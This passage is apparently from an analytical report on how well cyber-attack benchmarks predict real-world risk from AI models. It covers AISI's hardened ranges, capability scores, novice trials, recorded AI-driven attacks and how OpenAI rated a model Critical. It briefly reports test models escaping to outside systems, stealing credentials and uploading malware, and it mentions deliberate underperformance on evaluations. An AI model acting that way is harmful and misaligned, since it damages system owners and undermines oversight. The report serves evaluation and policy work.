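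The number of steps is a very poor measure of how hard an attack is, because the designers decide what counts as a step and one step may take far more work than another. The name of a range can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure there is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Zero Energy

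Unlike these two ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit a way through a business network that experts have designed to be secure. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

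The agent's objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and prove it by recovering one stored credential. This made success as easy to check as in a capture-the-flag task. AISI gave the agent no other instructions about what to do.

| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
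| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Headlines reported the time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's best attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. By median time and cost, GPT-6.2 Astra was more than twice as efficient as GPT-6 Astra.

One model can fail every attempt and the next succeed every time without a sudden leap in ability, because the chances of completing each step multiply. Over 32 independent steps, a model with a 90% chance at each step would finish about 3% of its attacks, and one with a 99.9% chance would finish about 97%. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have failed because it lacked one ability that the range required, or enough resources. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

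There is some evidence that narrow tasks fail to measure an ability used in longer attacks. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses about the hardened systems, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A narrow task with a planted flaw gives a model less reason to do this kind of research, so a suite of such tasks could easily fail to show which models can do it.

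AISI attached many caveats to these results. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of them:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with cyber-attacks, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for an intruder and responding.
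- AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had only those security updates that came out before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the outdated systems that build up in most organisations.
- A configuration error in a router let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be available only after they had broken into the outer ones.

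The last of these caveats matters most for long attacks. The models had no login credentials, but they could skip the first part of the intended attack. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access, so neither range shows that a model can get into a network from outside and then complete the attack. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside.

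The configuration error weakens the comparison between models much less. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same unintended access as both Astra models, it failed despite that advantage, while they succeeded every time.

### Small gaps on single tasks, large gaps on scenarios

Irregular's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra allow a comparison of how much the newer model gained on each kind of test:

| Test by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
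|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | 6 |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% | 1 |
| Scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% | 32 |
| Real systems (FrontierCyber) | 15% | 38% | 23 |

FrontierCyber's percentages are the share of challenges solved, and the others are average success rates.

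GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller in percentage points on single tasks than on scenarios, and much of that difference arose because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum score on single tasks. On scenarios, success rose from 27% to 59%, an almost fourfold increase in the odds. The same increase in odds would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 94% to 98% on network attacks and from 85% to 96% on vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra gained slightly more than that on both. Its basic skills may therefore have improved at least as much as its performance on scenarios, so the scores don't establish that the models differ mainly in how well they combine those skills.

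Evasion is the exception, because the score hardly moved even though neither model was close to the maximum. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once. The two it never solved must be evasion tasks, since it averaged 100% on the rest. The suite has so few tasks that two unsolved ones can keep a whole category's average low.

The scenario results also suggest that GPT-6 Astra often failed because small risks of error compounded over many steps. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so it had the skills that nearly all of them required. But if the ten count equally towards its 59% average, it failed in about a third of its attempts at those nine. If missing skills were the only problem, it would have solved some scenarios every time and the others never.

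### Open-weight models on tasks and ranges

Narrow scores may predict success in longer attacks less well when the models compared come from different developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. It matched each open-weight model to the closed one it most resembled and counted the months between their releases.

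| Open-weight model | Most similar on narrow tasks | Most similar on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is the clearer example of a ranking that did not hold. It was level with Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest closed models for security work. GLM-5.2 was ahead of DeepSeek V4-Pro on both tests, so the narrow scores correctly predicted the order of the two open-weight models.

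The difference between GLM-5.2's two gaps could come from a small difference in performance. AISI measured each gap by matching the model with an earlier one, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart. A model that fell slightly short of Opus 4.6 would be matched with Opus 4.5, which would widen its gap by about three months. AISI also treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

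The low token limit on narrow tasks doesn't explain the difference. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. However, AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and it expects this slightly understated their ability. A poor fit between model and scaffold could reduce performance more over 100 million tokens than in a short task, but AISI did not test this.

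In the range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long attack. A tester could investigate by restarting the agent just past the step that stopped it. If it then made good progress, the likely cause would be one missing skill, which a suitable narrow task might have revealed. If it soon stalled again, the problem would more likely be planning or memory.

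### Choosing among 40 targets

Tests can fall between a single task and a full range by adding one difficulty at a time. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) adds the choice of target. It runs 40 web security challenges, taken from contests and existing benchmarks, on one simulated machine. The agent has to discover which services are there and what is wrong with them, decide which are worth pursuing, and give up on those where it makes no progress.

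Of the six models tested, Gemini 3 Pro did best, capturing 11 of 40 flags, and the other five captured between five and eight. The models also differed in how often they submitted false flags. GPT-5.2 submitted seven flags and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight, all of them correct, while 2 of Gemini 3 Pro's 13 were false. Most narrow benchmarks would record a false flag as another failure, but an attacker, or a company that has hired a tester, would want to know how often an agent falsely reports success.

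The ranking also differs from one based on single tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by seven points on the 200 NYU tasks, but it captured seven flags in CTFExplorer while Gemini 3 Pro captured 11. This is only weak evidence that choosing targets requires a separate skill, because the NYU tasks cover many fields besides web security, the scaffolds were different, and a difference of four flags in 40 could be chance.

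Two things make the results harder to interpret. The scaffold puts every service it finds in a queue and assigns a team of agents to each in turn, so the models make only part of the choice that the benchmark is meant to test. Rani and colleagues also don't report how the same models did on the same 40 challenges when given them one at a time. Without that comparison, the low scores may be due to hard challenges and small budgets as much as to the difficulty of choosing.

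A small additional test by Rani and colleagues bears more directly on long attacks. It consisted of two challenges, with five flags in total, in which the agent had to break into a public service to reach a second, hidden one. Of the six models, two captured two flags and four captured only one. The models could generally make the first break-in but seldom got much further, a weakness that a benchmark ending at the first flag would not reveal.

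### How much a forecaster can take from a narrow score

Large differences in narrow scores have so far predicted models' rank on longer attacks fairly well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by at least 16 points on expert-level tasks, and they were the first two models to finish The Last Ones. A low score also suggests that a model will fail, because every model that has finished that range in AISI's published results scored near the top on narrow tasks at the time. Differences of a few points, or between models from different developers, are much less reliable predictors.

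Predicting how often a model will finish a long attack is harder than ranking models. One way to try is with a time horizon, which at least accounts for the length of the work. AISI's July estimate was a 14-hour horizon at 80% reliability. If the success curve has a slope of 1, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of 56 hours, and a model with that horizon should complete a 20-hour attack about 74% of the time. By comparison, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones 60% of the time, and GPT-5.5 finished it 30% of the time.

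The forecast was therefore too high for both models, though with ten attempts each, only GPT-5.5's result is clearly below it. The comparison is rough because the leading models of July may have been stronger than those of May, and AISI's 20-hour figure is an estimate for the whole range. Even so, forecasting from the time horizon worked better than multiplying the success rates of individual steps, which could not account for the Cooling Tower result.

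Expert judgement was no more reliable. AISI had years of narrow results and several earlier ranges to draw on when it designed the Zero Energy range, which took five months to build. The Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

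## What do the scores say about real-world risk?

Narrow benchmarks measure only capability, meaning what a model can achieve when someone sets it a task. They don't measure risk, which is the harm to expect once people can use the model. Risk depends on capability, but also on who has access, what they want, which safeguards are on, how strong their targets' defences are and whether an attack is profitable. A model solved AISI's hardest range sooner than AISI expected, but even a perfect forecast would not have shown how much harm the model would do.

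### How capability turns into harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the harm from one type of attack into four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $20,000 of damage. The expected harm is $4 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate raises it to $8 million. A model that makes attempts cheap enough for each attacker to make 500 a year raises it to $40 million, even if the success rate stays at 2%. A benchmark score is evidence mainly about the chance of success. If the tester also reports costs, those give some idea of how many attempts attackers could afford.

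Murray and colleagues had to rely on judgement for the other factors. They modelled nine types of attack. For one type, nine security experts estimated each factor, given a model's scores on Cybench and another benchmark, BountyBench. Language models playing experts produced estimates for all nine types. For seven of them, the results implied that the AI of the time increased total risk. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage, which benchmarks don't measure, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

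A real capability can also make little difference in practice. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing emails, which language models write well. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly that year, after a free provider of web domains shut down. Writing the emails had probably never held phishers back, so a test of email writing would have measured the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools.

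Access and safeguards can affect real-world risk as much as a model's skill does. An anonymous user may get far less out of a model than a verified user, as GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on Cybench showed. But safeguards do little to restrain someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

### What a narrow test leaves out

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the limits of a suite of 50 CTF challenges from Irregular. The challenges are isolated from outside networks and don't test whether a model can keep access to a system, find new vulnerabilities at scale or attack hardened targets. The developer concludes that a strong score is "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers.

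The omissions don't all bias the reading in the same direction:

| What a typical narrow test leaves out | Effect on the reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Overstates risk | Nobody blocks the agent or repairs the flaw during the attempt |
| Penalties for being noticed | Overstates risk | A failed attempt costs only tokens, and the agent can try again |
| Doubt about whether a flaw exists | Overstates risk | The agent knows that persistence can pay off |
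| Choice of target | Either | The agent doesn't have to find a weak target, but it can't abandon a strong one for an easier one |
| Skilled human help and custom tools | Understates risk | A determined attacker may get more out of the model than the tester did |

The risk of detection can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If each failure also had a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the agent out, that chance would fall to 46%.

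The CyberGym results show roughly how much it helps to know about a flaw. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws when it had a written description of them and 3.5% when it had only the source code. The lower figure leaves out any other flaws the model found, so it understates how well the model could search. But every program in the benchmark contained a flaw, which a real attacker can't count on. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds half the time on vulnerable systems, a success costs $20 on average when every system is vulnerable. If only one system in ten is vulnerable and the attacker can't tell which, it costs $200.

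Some evidence also supports the last row of the table. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise.

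No single correction can turn a score into a measure of risk, because what the benchmarks leave out matters more to some attackers than to others. A spy who needs to stay hidden in one well-guarded network will do worse than the scores suggest. A criminal who will take any victim cares much less about being noticed and can move on from any target that resists.

### RAND's studies of novices

Tests of agents acting alone also leave out the person directing them. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to find out how much AI helps people with little or no expertise in attacking systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked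 without AI. The challenges included three complete attack chains.

The trial found little clear benefit from AI. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but neither this gain nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals.

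A statistically insignificant result from a trial this small is weak evidence that AI didn't help. If half the participants were novices, each group had only about 40 of them, and the margin of error on a difference in completion rates would be roughly 20 points. The trial could easily have missed a real gain of 18 points.

Within months, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported different results on the same challenges. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

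Despite the title, no novices took part in this second study. The researchers inferred from their own work that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, but a novice might not recognise a hung process. The study also can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of replacing a chatbot with an agent. On one target, a model built on progress left by a different model, so not every reported time and cost is for a fresh start. But these caveats are too small to explain the whole difference from the trial, where participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

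Other evidence suggests that human skill still matters. In a contest run by Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The contest wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in May that people using the newest cyber models in real settings had found that the models may still need significant human expertise.

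Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests on passive, vulnerable systems are close to saturation and that testers should add defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They admit that tests with defenders cost more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. To compare models, testers would therefore have to keep the defence the same, perhaps by automating it.

### Are the tests too easy or too hard?

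Slater told Axios that the tests cover "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities." He thinks testers are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He wants tests that resemble working company systems and record how much effort an attack takes. His company sells AI-run attack simulations, so it would benefit from such a change, but AISI and Irregular have reached similar conclusions from their own results.

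Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues by contrast that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges, because criminals want easy money rather than a test of their skills. They still earn enough from years-old flaws that companies have never fixed, so they have little need for new ones. On this view, the difficulty of the challenges a model can solve is the wrong measure of its risk. A model that can't solve an expert-level puzzle may still be very useful to a criminal if it can cheaply and reliably exploit an old flaw on thousands of neglected machines.

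Sanabria commented on Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), which scores models on finding vulnerabilities and attacking a simulated network. He likes its relative simplicity but wishes it included cost figures, and he assumes the models faced no defenders or security controls. He argues that a high score doesn't mean a model can break into any company.

Both critics can be right, because they are considering different attacks. Slater's criticism applies to attacks on well-defended organisations, where a narrow score leaves out most of what the attacker has to do. Sanabria's applies to opportunistic crime, where even a model with an unimpressive score may be capable enough. If he is right, a strong CTF score isn't even necessary for real harm, contrary to the Beam report. A developer that cites a low score as evidence that its model is safe should therefore also test the model on cheap,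 simple attacks.

### Do the tested skills work on real systems?

CyberGym provides direct evidence that benchmark scores are relevant to real-world risk. Its tasks require agents to reproduce known flaws, but Wang and colleagues report that their agents also found 34 unknown ones.

Nine of these flaws were by-products of the benchmark runs (the paper's introduction counts ten). Agents had produced 759 inputs that crashed a program even after its developers had fixed the flaw being tested, and 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates, the researchers were left with nine new flaws, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days.

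The other 25 came from an open search of 431 projects, in which the agents received the source code but no hint that it contained a flaw. GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found seven, with four in common. Google's service had already been testing these projects automatically and had missed these flaws. The agents produced only crashes, not working exploits.

GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym itself when it had time to reason, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are too few to support that claim, because their benchmark ranking would match their real-world ranking half the time even if the benchmark measured nothing relevant.

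During tests in 2026, some AI models got into outside systems, which showed that their skills work outside a sandbox. Some of them stole login credentials and uploaded malware, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), but these accidents don't show how often criminals would succeed.

Attackers now use the same skills deliberately. In the best-documented case, a security researcher could watch the campaign because the attacker had left the control software exposed. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal, the attacker gave AI agents a few terse instructions and left them to attack more than 1,200 shopping websites. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The researcher estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

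A success rate of one in twelve would look poor in a benchmark, but it was enough for this attacker because each target cost only about $4 and the attacker lost little by failing. Irregular considers a low success rate falsely reassuring under these conditions. The case also shows why a count of break-ins doesn't measure harm. One victim said the attacker had reached only a site with product support information, another had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker had taken.

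*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker that the security writer Daniel Miessler built, puts such cases in context. It lists 289 published reports of attacks since 2023 in which someone used AI or is credibly suspected of having done so:

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

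In the remaining attacks, the AI only assisted a person. Some of those are frauds involving cloned voices or faked video, which no CTF challenge tests. The totals include only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so part of the growth may come from investigators looking harder. Closer investigation is a less convincing explanation for the rising share of attacks in which AI did the work, although reporters may find those cases more newsworthy. The tracker rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, but only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers.

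Google's reports suggest the same. In May, Google disclosed the first known case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. Sanabria, writing between the two reports, had seen little evidence that AI-made exploits for unknown flaws were becoming the norm, which is consistent with there being one known case.

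Attackers don't necessarily use the skills that testers measure most. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 84.4% used Anthropic's models for some form of evasion, while only 6.5% used them to move through a network. Many narrow suites test evasion lightly or not at all. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it may miss the most careful attackers. Even so, the results suggest that a higher score in cryptography or reverse engineering may make little difference to most people who misuse these models.

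### Has anyone compared scores with outcomes?

No published study appears to show how well a model's benchmark scores predict what attackers achieve with it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, warns that capability measures do not estimate how likely real incidents are. Murray and colleagues connect scores to harm only through estimates. The CyberGym comparison uses real software but includes only two models and no attackers.

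A proper study would require data on which model each attacker used, how many attempts they made and what happened in each. Public records seldom contain this information. The tracker lists a model for only 119 of its 289 cases, and failed attacks mostly go unreported, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The shopping-site campaign is an exception only because someone could observe both failures and successes. Even there, the attacker appeared to be using both DeepSeek and Claude Code, and the published account doesn't separate their results.

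A weaker model may also be used in more attacks than a stronger one because it is cheaper, easier to get or less likely to refuse, which would distort the comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people can rarely tell with confidence from reports of attacks whether a trend is due to AI or to something unrelated.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security teams build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. Developers are well placed to contribute because they can see failed attempts on their own services, but they can't see what people do with open-weight models on private machines. Until such a database exists, estimating harm from a benchmark score will depend on expert opinion and a handful of well-observed cases.

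### Defenders have the same models

The ability to find flaws is as useful to a system's maintainers as to its attackers. Anthropic describes its models' success at CTF challenges as a by-product of building generally useful assistants, and it assigned researchers to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) treats measuring attack skills as an essential first step towards better defence. A Pentagon official told Defense One (2026) that all the big technology companies were using cyber models to look for vulnerabilities and trying to automate patching.

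A model with a higher score can raise or lower real-world risk, depending on whether attackers or defenders use it first and how quickly they act. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests measuring only attack leave out the benefits to defenders, which makes the scores look more alarming than they should.

Defenders don't benefit automatically, though, because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model has turned it into a working exploit, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and get everyone to install it. Wang and colleagues reported all 34 of their new flaws, and developers had patched ten by the time the paper appeared. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) notes that few tests measure whether an agent can defend a system under attack while keeping it running.

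The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term and expresses hope that defences will scale better later. That shift is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. IAPS, a policy institute, warns in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that hospitals, schools and other frequent targets with few resources may struggle to keep up. The same model can therefore pose very different risks to different organisations. One with old, unpatched systems may be at greater risk from a cheap model with middling scores than a well-defended bank is from the best model.

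## How do developers and governments use the results?

Nobody can yet convert a benchmark score into expected harm, but developers and governments still have to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. Several AI developers have therefore published frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability in advance and set precautions for each. They use scores as evidence of which level a model has reached.

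### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards.

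In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, as given in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

- Without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

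Neither condition includes a benchmark or a passing score, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many", which targets count as hardened and whether a strategy is novel. Most narrow tasks also give the model part of what the conditions require it to work out itself. ExploitBench, for example, supplies the flaw, and nearly every narrow task supplies the objective.

Narrow scores first affected how OpenAI planned for its High level, which includes models that can develop working exploits for some unknown flaws. After its models' CTF scores almost tripled in three months, the company announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. The scores made it unwise to assume that the next model would fall short of High, though they didn't prove that any model had reached it. In February 2026 OpenAI released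 the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

OpenAI acted at once on a finding of "cannot rule out", which is much weaker than "has reached". It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

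By September 1, OpenAI had enough further evidence to rate Astra Critical, the first model to get that rating. OpenAI described three main pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Full score | Whether Astra knew the flaws from training, and whether it could find flaws by itself |
| 20 newer flaws in the same software | Far more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol, with two unknown flaws found along the way | Whether the skill extends to other software |
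| Expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | Unknown flaws found in both, and working exploits built from them | How many other systems Astra could break into |

The full ExploitBench score can't have decided the matter alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored well on it and stayed at High. The newer flaws separated the two models much more clearly, but they were all in one program, and other people had already found them.

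The expert-led tests came much closer to the first condition because they used real, well-defended systems and left Astra to find the flaws. But the condition requires many examples, and the tests provided only two, a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. The inference is reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in general use. How strong it is depends on details the announcement omits, such as how many attempts Astra needed and how much the experts helped.

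As OpenAI described them, neither the benchmarks nor the expert-led tests covered a complete attack starting from a high-level goal, so they provide little evidence about the second condition. The closest public evidence came later, when Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy range, though whether its strategy was novel in OpenAI's sense is again a matter of judgement.

The Critical rating delayed the release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI decided that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on September 3. OpenAI first gave the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra describe the model with Daybreak Blue access, so ordinary users should get considerably less out of the model.

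According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own weaknesses. The company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt work unrelated to security.

### Why a high score leads to more testing

A developer can stop investigating after a low score on a narrow benchmark, because the score supports the argument that the model is incapable of doing serious harm through cyberattacks. If the score is high, the developer can no longer use it to support that argument and has to run a better test.

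A low score on a cheap narrow benchmark can be much stronger evidence than a high one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. On the benchmark, 99% of dangerous models would score high, but so would half of the harmless ones. A high score would then raise the developer's estimate to about 33%, while a low score would reduce it to about 0.5%.

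- If the model scores low, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%, and the developer can reasonably stop there.
- If the model scores high, the chance rises only to about 33%. That is too high to ignore but too low to justify calling the model dangerous.
- The developer then hires experts to run a test that 90% of dangerous models would pass but only 5% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance rises to about 90%, provided that the two tests don't make the same mistakes.

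How reassuring a low score is depends almost entirely on the assumption that 99% of dangerous models score high. If refusals, a small token budget or deliberate underperformance caused one dangerous model in five to score low, a model with a low score would still have a 9% chance of being dangerous.

As models improve, harmless ones start to score high too. Once 99% of both harmless and dangerous models score high, a high score leaves the estimate at its initial 20%, so the benchmark no longer helps with this decision.

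### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models and turned to harder tests. OpenAI later did the same after Astra got a full score on ExploitBench.

The two companies' frameworks differ more than their tests. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it. A developer can restrict a model without a threshold, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but outsiders then have no fixed standard for judging whether the company restricted the right models.

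Google DeepMind does have a cyber threshold. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold if it helps attackers carry out high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Because this threshold is defined by harm rather than skill, CTF scores are even further from measuring it than they are from measuring OpenAI's conditions.

Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, which a model should cross before it reaches the full one, to get an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold in 2025 but, in the company's judgement, not the full one. Google DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards. As with Astra, the high score led to more testing rather than an immediate verdict.

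### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Governments have fewer options when a foreign company is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment, which gave defenders information about the model a few days before the weights were due.

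The institutes used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range. The ExploitBench scores below are the more precise versions in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run any code (of 41) | 0 | not given | 20 |
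| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes also placed the models on a combined scale of cyber capability, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. A model that solves a task half the time would be 400 points behind one that solves it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position has a wider 95% interval than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

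They charted 95% intervals for the ExploitBench scores too. For the plain counts, the Wilson method gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. No successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on similar tasks. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%.

That single success matters more than its interval suggests. The institutes concluded from the range that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access and told it to do so. An official who had seen only its zero on ExploitBench might have concluded that it couldn't carry out a serious attack. Breaking into a vulnerable network evidently doesn't require the ability to take full control of a modern browser engine, so scoring zero on that harder, narrow benchmark was no evidence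 that the model would fail in the range.

Press coverage concentrated on the ranking. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with the gap between 32.2% and 76.2%. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The models may therefore differ much less in what an ordinary attacker could get from them than in their scores.

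The reassuring part of the assessment was also soon out of date. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched a leading US model from June on three new ranges.

### The US government's classified benchmark

The United States has made a secret benchmark part of its policy on new models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies until August 1 to complete two tasks.

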